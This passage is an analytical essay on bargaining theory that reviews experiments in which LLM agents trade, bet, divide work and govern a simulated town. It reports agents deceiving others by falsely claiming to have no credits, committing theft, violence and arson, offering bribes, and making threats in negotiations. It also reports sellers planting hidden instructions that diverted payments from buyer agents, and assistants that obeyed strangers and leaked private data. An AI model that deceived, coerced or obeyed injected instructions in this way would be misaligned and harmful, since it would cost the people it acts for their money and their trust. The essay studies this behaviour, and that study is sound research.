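In *Waiting to Persuade*, Yildiz later described another reason for delay. Someone who believes they are in a strong position also expects events to convince the other side. Suppose a preliminary ruling next month will make it clear who would win the inheritance. Ann and Bob are each 80 percent sure that it will favour them and that the other will then give way. If a month's delay costs each of them 5 units, both expect 75 from waiting, so neither will accept an equal split today. They can settle once the ruling comes, but the delay will have wasted 10 units in total. If the ruling were years away and the delay cost each of them 40, they would settle now.

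The disagreement that prevents a fixed settlement could also be the basis for a bet. For example, if a private arbitrator would decide as the court would but charge Ann and Bob only 1 unit each, they would each expect 79 from arbitration, compared with 70 from a trial. Yildiz shows in *Bargaining over Risky Assets* that if people can write contracts for every efficient division of the risks, immediate agreement is always a possible equilibrium. Optimism is therefore most harmful when the parties can agree only on a fixed split.

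### Different evidence and different starting points

Ann and Bob might disagree about rain because they have seen different evidence. Suppose both began at 50 percent, and each then saw a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time. Ann's predicted rain and Bob's predicted a dry day. When Ann offers to take the machine on wet days, Bob can infer what her forecast said. The two forecasts are equally reliable, so they cancel out and he goes back to 50 percent. Ann can likewise infer Bob's forecast from his eagerness to accept, and then neither expects to gain from the deal.

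Aumann (1976) proved a general version of this in *Agreeing to disagree*. People have common knowledge of a fact if they all know it, all know that the others know it, and so on without end. If two people started with the same probabilities (the same prior) and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal.

Even people who already agree may learn from hearing each other's opinions. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. Suppose one ball in ten is white and both people draw a white one. Each thinks the other probably drew a black ball, so each is 90 percent sure that exactly one of the two balls drawn was white. Once they share these opinions, they and anyone else listening can tell that both balls were white, because someone who had drawn a black ball would have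 put the chance at 10 percent.

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey applied the same reasoning to markets in 1982. Their no-trade theorem shows that if people share a prior and have already made every trade that their tastes and attitudes to risk justify, new private information gives them no reason to trade again, because anyone who wants to trade reveals that they know something. *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (2013) states a closely related theorem. With finitely many possibilities, people share a prior if and only if there is no bet that they all want to make and commonly know they all want to make.

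So Ann and Bob could still want to make a bet like theirs after discussing it openly only if they started from different priors. Critch's formula assumes this kind of disagreement, in which people know what the others believe and still don't change their minds. Critch suggests that Ann might trade some of her weight for evidence that Bob has seen and she hasn't.

Gilboa and colleagues take the huge volume of trading in financial markets as a sign that people's priors differ. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since people may instead be trading because they fail to think through what other people's offers reveal.

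### Betting among Claude agents

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) measured how information affects wealth when AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, bet against one another. Qian published the predictions and success criteria before running the tests. In the main test, the agents had to guess the state of a world made of three random bits. They knew that all eight states were equally likely. Each agent saw part of the world, sometimes through an unreliable sensor, and gave a probability for every state.

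Qian treated these probabilities as bets in a shared pool, which the winners divide in proportion to what they bet on the actual outcome. Each agent's wealth is then multiplied by the probability it gave to that outcome, divided by the average bet on it. Critch's weights change in the same way.

The theory predicts that if one agent has more information than another, its wealth will grow faster by exactly the difference. Qian measured information by how far an agent's probabilities moved from the starting odds, in units called nats. Learning one bit for certain provides 0.693 nats, and learning it from a sensor that is wrong 10 percent of the time provides 0.368. The difference is 0.325 nats, so the ratio of the better-informed agent's wealth to the other's should grow by about 38 percent a round. In the tests, the difference in growth rates never departed from the difference in information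 by more than 0.046 nats, within the limit of 0.05 that Qian had set.

Qian also ran a live market of 40 rounds in which three agents saw the same bit. One had a perfect sensor, and the other two had sensors that were wrong 10 percent and 25 percent of the time. In all five runs, the agent with the perfect sensor ended up with at least 99.9 percent of the money.

Qian expected two agents with the same information to finish with about equal wealth, but they did so in only two of the four runs that could be scored. The agents often bet everything on one answer, so a single wrong bet could permanently ruin one of them. A joint agent that used Critch's weights would carry the same risk if its owners made forecasts with complete certainty.

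The experiment is good evidence that a capable model can turn simple evidence into accurate probabilities, and that a betting pool then rewards the agents that know most. It is weaker evidence for the growth law, because that law is a mathematical identity whenever the reported probabilities are exactly right. Qian also tested only one model, in very small worlds.

Qian's experiment also doesn't test what happens when agents start from different priors, because its agents shared a prior and differed only in what they saw. Qian made them bet in a pool where one agent could gain only what the others lost. An agent that knew its rivals had better sensors would have done best to keep its money, and the no-trade theorem predicts that agents would decline to bet if they could.

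## What happened when AI agents were left to deal

Qian's agents could only bet against one another. Other researchers have had groups of AI agents trade goods, divide up work or run a simulated town, which comes closer to free bargaining. The results range from a week of friendly haggling to a town where all ten agents died within four days. They make more sense if we ask of each experiment whether the agents' goals conflicted, how much structure the researchers supplied, and which of the four failures occurred.

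### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's market most resembled everyday trade. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then bargained on the office's messaging system without consulting them again. In the run whose results were honored, more than 500 items were on offer and the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

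Sellers wanted high prices and buyers wanted low ones, but the conflict was mild because anyone could try another partner and the agents' owners were colleagues. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Its promise to honour the trades also spared the agents the risk that Hobbes's bargainers faced, of keeping their side of a deal first and then finding that the other side didn't.

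Some unsold items may have had no willing buyer, so they don't prove an impasse. Comparing runs gives better evidence, because Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. The agents made 782 deals in all. Only 161 items sold more than once, and at one sale per run these account for at most 644 deals. So if each deal was for one item, at least 138 items sold in one run and stayed unsold in the other three. Sometimes the buyer will have spent the money on something better, but in other cases the agents probably missed a deal that both buyer and seller would have welcomed.

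Owners got better prices when a stronger model bargained for them. In two of the runs, each owner had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Yet owners rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 owners who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

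One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Neither side made threats or wasted time, and both agents agreed to the price, so none of the four failures occurred. But the deal may not have been individually rational for the owner, because an agent that has talked to him for ten minutes can misjudge what he wants.

### Four hundred agents and a search engine

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a larger market at Microsoft. In its bigger version, 100 agents shopped on behalf of customers and 300 sold on behalf of businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The agents could search, propose orders, pay, receive replies and send messages saying whatever they liked.

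Each customer wanted certain dishes and amenities, such as parking or live music, and a meal that lacked even one of them was worth nothing to that customer. If the dishes usually cost $20, a meal with everything the customer asked for was worth $40, so a customer who bought it for $18 gained $22. A customer who wanted parking and paid $18 at a restaurant without it lost the whole $18. The sellers didn't know the customers' budgets, and the customers' agents had to ask about prices and amenities.

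When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain for customers. Agents could therefore settle the details by talking once the right parties had met. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, though the leading companies' models still did better than someone who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

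When the list of search results grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but didn't make better purchases as a result.

The agents also tended to take the first proposal they received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time depending on the model and the market. They hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave a proposal a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Unlike the bargainers in Rubinstein's model, these agents could have waited to compare offers without hurting the customer's result, since the scoring did not penalize delay. If businesses learned about the habit, they would have more reason to reply quickly than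 to cut prices or improve the food.

So this market's main weakness was the difficulty of finding the right partner. Customers failed to trade with the restaurant that suited them best because the two never talked, or because another restaurant had replied sooner. This casts some doubt on Krier's picture of agents bargaining with millions of others, although he was imagining better agents than these.

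Bansal and colleagues had some sellers lie by claiming fake awards, inventing food-poisoning scares about competitors, or hiding false instructions for the customer's agent in their own descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics, but GPT-4o and two small open models were not. The false instructions often diverted all of those three models' payments to the dishonest seller. The platform handled payments but offered no refunds or reviews, so customers could not get their money back or warn others.

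### Barter, planners and money

Both markets had money. In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, the writer Rohit Krishnan and the economist Alex Imas tested whether AI agents could do without it. Each agent started with one good and succeeded if it got the different one it wanted. In each round, every agent submitted one action in a fixed format rather than conversing freely.

| Arrangement | Result |
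|---|---|
| Barter | Worked in very small groups, but less than half the time with 8 to 12 agents |
| A central planner | Slightly better than barter |
| Credit notes that agents could give each other | A few more trades, but no lasting improvement |
| An exchange with bids, offers and prices | Every agent succeeded |

Agents that bartered had the same trouble Ann, Bob and Cleo had when they could only swap food in pairs. Eight agents form 28 pairs and twelve form 66, so the search for a trade grows much faster than the group. On the exchange, the number of messages grew only in proportion to the number of agents. With eight agents, the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23.

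Every agent succeeded on the exchange, so it must have been possible to give all of them what they wanted. When agents failed under barter, they had reached an impasse even though their goals were compatible.

This also makes the planner's result hard to interpret. Krishnan and Imas connect it to the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central authority can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. But they had introduced the planner to give the agents omniscience. If it knew what everyone had and wanted, it only needed to send each good to the agent that wanted it, which a short ordinary program could do. The poor result is probably better evidence of how well these models planned, or carried out a plan, than of whether Hayek was right.

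The credit notes are more relevant to the view that bargainers will make their own rules. If the agents had begun to accept one another's notes and pass them on, the notes would have become money. The models could explain in conversation why this was a good idea, but they didn't do it. This is only weak evidence against Ngo's expectation that intelligent agents will foresee a failure and agree on a way around it, because an agent with one formatted action per round had little opportunity to propose a currency and persuade the others to adopt it.

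Krishnan and Imas conclude that an economy of AI agents needs more design from above. Their exchange added both a medium of exchange and a central place where everyone could see bids and offers, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Coase's followers would not be very troubled by the result in any case, because they usually assume that money already exists.

### Teams that shared a task

If agents want the same thing, they don't need to bargain over who gains, but they still have to decide who does what. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared ways of deciding this in teams of AI agents working on business problems. The table gives the results for teams of eight agents, all running GPT-4.1-mini. Another model marked each solution for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical use, on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

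| Arrangement | How the agents divided the work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Each agent saw the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or sat out | 0.724 |
| Central coordinator | One agent gave roles to all the others | 0.640 |
| Announced intentions | Everyone announced a role, then everyone made a final choice | 0.510 |
| Full autonomy | Everyone chose at the same time, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

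These scores undercut the paper's title. The best teams had no assigned roles, but they worked in an order that Dochkina imposed. Teams with a boss did clearly better than fully autonomous teams, so dropping the hierarchy helped only when another structure replaced it.

The comparison was only a limited test of free bargaining, even though some agents had "full autonomy". None of the four arrangements let the team talk until it had agreed on a division of work, as most people would. Agents with full autonomy could not see or discuss what the others were choosing, so several would pick the same job. Letting them announce their intentions hardly helped, perhaps because an agent could change its choice after hearing the others and cause a new clash.

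Stronger models seem to need less structure. In another test with eight agents, Dochkina compared teams that chose their own roles with teams that had fixed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5 percent higher when choosing roles, while GLM-5, an open model, scored 9.6 percent lower. With 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on moderately hard tasks, the fixed order again beat the coordinator, by 0.875 to 0.767. That comparison has no score for full autonomy, so we don't know whether full autonomy would have worked better with a stronger model.

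In the hardest tasks, the team might have to advise a company whose chief executive, lawyers and finance chief all wanted different things. GPT-4.1-mini's average score was 0.614 on these tasks, compared with 0.948 on the next-hardest level. But the agents were writing about other people's disagreements and had none of their own.

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) instead organized teams through a market. At each step of a problem, the agents that judge themselves able to help enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward its own action earns.

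Suppose a planner wins the first step with a bid of 3, which goes to the house. An agent that does the calculations then bids 5, which goes to the planner. A checker bids 6, which goes to the calculator, and collects a reward of 10 for a correct answer. The planner gains 2, the calculator 1 and the checker 4. If the answer had been wrong, the checker would have lost 6. An agent can therefore profit from an early step only if it leaves the problem in a state that others will pay to take over.

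Agents also pay rent between tasks. Those that run out of money disappear, and the system replaces them with new agents and makes altered copies of rich ones. This resembles Ngo's proposal to auction the right to carry out plans, but these agents didn't choose the auction, negotiate within it or decide what to bid. Each agent received a fixed bid when it entered, slightly higher than its rivals' bids, so that it would get at least one chance to act.

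In its best run, a team built from a small Llama model improved with practice from 15.9 to 57.0 percent correct on a set of mathematics problems. The same model working alone and without restrictions scored 51.9 percent. But when Qi and colleagues tested variations of their rules, they reported an average of 43.9 percent for the original system, below the single model's score. Higher rents or different rewards lowered the average further, to between 39.0 and 41.8 percent.

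The comparison with ordinary discussion is more relevant to free bargaining. On questions about company accounts, the market team scored 60 percent and a team whose members debated scored 50 percent. The market had 30 practice tasks to remove weak agents, so its advantage may have come more from selection than from prices.

The four failures could not have done much harm to these teams or to Dochkina's. The agents competed for turns and money, but all the rewards came from success on the task, and no agent could gain by wrecking another's work and keeping the proceeds. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the teams had only 10 to 17 agents and that humans still designed the rules. Su, one of the researchers, would like future agents to judge which rules help them and propose better ones, which would test Ngo's idea much more directly.

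### One town, five populations

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents far more freedom. Ten agents lived in a simulated town for 15 days, with more than 120 possible actions. They needed energy and other resources to stay alive. They could trade and give away credits, form alliances, steal, punch one another and burn buildings down. They could also change the town's rules or remove an agent if 70 percent voted in favor.

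The town had money, a voting rule and a constitution that banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. The bans were only text in the agents' instructions, and the software let any agent break them. Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI ran the same town with four different models and once with a mixture of models.

| Model running the agents | Alive after 15 days | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed lies about having no credits |
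|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 12 | 3 |
| All four models mixed | 3 of 10 | 15 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |

The Claude agents committed no thefts, assaults or arson. The Grok agents all died within four days amid violence and fires. Desmarais, in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, gives 183 crimes for Grok and more than 680 for Gemini. These figures may use a broader definition of crime than the company's paper, in which Akkil and colleagues count 237 crimes in the mixed town, compared with the 352 Desmarais gives.

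GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes, but they died because they neglected to keep themselves supplied and never voted on the proposals before them. More courts or police would not have helped, because the problem was incompetence.

The Grok town ended in ruin, as Hobbes would have expected where nobody enforces the rules. The Claude agents lived under the same unenforced rules and kept the peace for all 15 days. Because the outcome depended on which agents lived in the town, it is hard to predict from the structure alone whether free bargaining will end in chaos.

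The Claude agents also made their own rules, as Ngo would expect. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and added articles, including ones on taxing inaction and holding agents to their wagers. But 98 percent of the votes were in favour, so these agents seldom had to settle a serious disagreement. Agents in the mixed town disagreed more. They cast the most votes, and only around 55 percent were in favour, well below the 70 percent that a proposal needed.

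Peaceful agents could still cheat. In the most common trick, an agent announced that it had no credits left and would soon shut down, then asked several neighbours for one credit each, while the records showed it had unspent credits. This happened 18 times in the Claude town, so a ban on deception was evidently not enough to prevent it. People bargaining over a cart have the same reason to misstate their own position.

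The most direct evidence on bargaining comes from attempts to buy votes. In the Grok town alone, agents made about 25 explicit offers to pay for a vote and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed vote purchases and no completed bribes. One purchase was a swap of one vote for another. In the other, the seller took the credits, then publicly disowned the deal and returned them. Bribe offers failed because the promised money never arrived, the recipient voted the other way, or someone returned the payment. Shepsle and Weingast's legislators had the same difficulty trading votes.

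An agent's neighbours also affected its behaviour. Grok agents broke the rules on violence, theft and arson in 4.6 percent of their actions when every agent ran on Grok, but in only 0.4 percent in the mixed town. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 offences. Claude agents committed three, though they had committed none when every agent ran on Claude. The mixed town had only a few agents of each kind, and these figures come from one run, so the size of the change is uncertain.

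Enforcement might have saved the Grok town. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town to test their own software. There were no crimes when the software blocked them in advance, but punishing offenders afterwards didn't change how they behaved.

*Agents of Chaos*, another much-discussed experiment, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, had twenty researchers try to break AI assistants that had email accounts and control of a computer. They mainly found security failures, such as assistants obeying strangers and leaking private information, so the experiment has little to do with bargaining between agents.

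### Two fleets and one road

Agents in the town could ignore one another for days. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) studied a much purer conflict, in which one agent's gain was the other's loss. One agent represented all the self-driving cars on a road, the other represented all the human-driven cars, and they had to divide the road space between them.

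The agents took turns for up to five rounds, each claiming a share of the road and sending a message. They had a deal if their two claims added up to no more than the whole road. Each round of delay reduced the deal's value by a tenth. If they had no deal after five rounds, each side got a share in proportion to its number of cars.

This makes it easy to recognize an impasse. Suppose there are twice as many human-driven cars as self-driving ones. Without a deal, the human side gets two thirds of the road and the self-driving side gets one third, but after five rounds these shares are worth only 44 and 22 percent. Both sides would have done about 50 percent better by agreeing to the same shares in the first round. The agents could have worked this out from the traffic figures and the rule, both of which they knew.

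The AI agents reached agreement in 69.4 percent of 1,080 negotiations, but the rate depended heavily on their instructions. Pairs told to get as much of the road as possible agreed about 30 percent of the time, pairs told to be fair agreed at least 99 percent of the time, and mixed pairs fell in between.

In Anthropic's market, by contrast, owners who asked for aggressive bargaining were not significantly less likely to sell their goods. One possible reason is that a seller whose talks broke down could turn to another buyer, while the two fleets had only each other. Another is that Claude may be better at bargaining hard without losing the deal than Gemma3-12B, the model used for the driving agents, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

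Zhou and colleagues looked for a pattern they call conflict escalation, in which one agent presses the other to give way or dismisses its position, and the other responds by claiming more of the road. It occurred in all 330 negotiations that broke down and in only 20 of the 750 that succeeded. In one failure, the agents' claims totaled 105 percent of the road in the first round and 142 percent in the last, by which time they were making threats.

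Escalation did not necessarily cause every breakdown. Zhou and colleagues point out that failed talks run for all five rounds, which gives the agents more chances to escalate. Raising a claim also pushes the total further above 100 percent, so the pattern partly describes what failing to agree looks like.

Harsh words by themselves made little difference to whether talks succeeded. After one agent pressed the other to give way, the other pressed back 43 percent of the time in successful talks and 42 percent in failed ones. But the agent under pressure raised its claim more often in failed talks (67 percent of the time) than in successful ones (42 percent). Talks in which an agent kept arguing while asking for less tended to end in a deal.

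### Few tests combined conflict with a change of rules

| Experiment | How far goals conflicted | What the researchers varied | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mildly, over prices | Models | Probably some missed deals |
| Bansal and colleagues | Over prices and customers | Models, search and sellers' honesty | Poor matches and fraud |
| Krishnan and Imas | Hardly at all | Structure | Impasse |
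| Dochkina | Not at all | Structure and models | Duplicated work |
| Qi and colleagues | Over turns, with a shared task | Market rules and models | Weaker results under altered rules |
| Akkil and colleagues | Over scarce resources | Models | Violence, theft and broken promises |
| Zhou and colleagues | Directly, over one road | Goals and traffic | Impasse |

The experiments that changed the structure most gave the agents little to fight over, while those with serious conflict mostly kept the structure the same and changed the models or their instructions. The rebuilt Grok town is an exception, but it tested whether software could prevent crimes, not whether agents would keep their bargains. So we can't say whether free conversation would have helped the aggressive drivers who failed to agree or made things worse.

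None of the experiments found cycling, but there were few chances for it to occur. Sales in the markets were final, the teams had no spoils to divide, and the driving agents bargained in pairs, with no third party to offer either one a better deal. Cycling was possible in the town, which had ten agents, resources worth taking and majorities that could reverse earlier votes, but the Grok agents died before they had passed much that could be repealed.

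Most of the groups were also small, and the longest experiment lasted only 15 days. Ellickson's ranchers kept their bargains partly because they expected to be neighbours for years, and agents that trade for a week or talk for five rounds have no such reason. Longer experiments might therefore turn out better, or they might give quarrels more time to grow, as happened in the Gemini town.

Many of these experiments also used small or cheap models to save money, and developers have since replaced most of those models. A newer model may well compare several offers before buying a meal. It is harder to guess whether newer models would do better in a real conflict, because an agent that can find a good compromise can usually also find a more effective threat.

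A more direct test would take two aggressive agents and one road and change only the rules. Some pairs would use the five-round procedure, others would talk freely until a deadline, and the rest could first agree on their own procedure, such as letting one agent divide the road and the other choose. The researchers could then add a third fleet, so that any two could make a deal and leave the other out.
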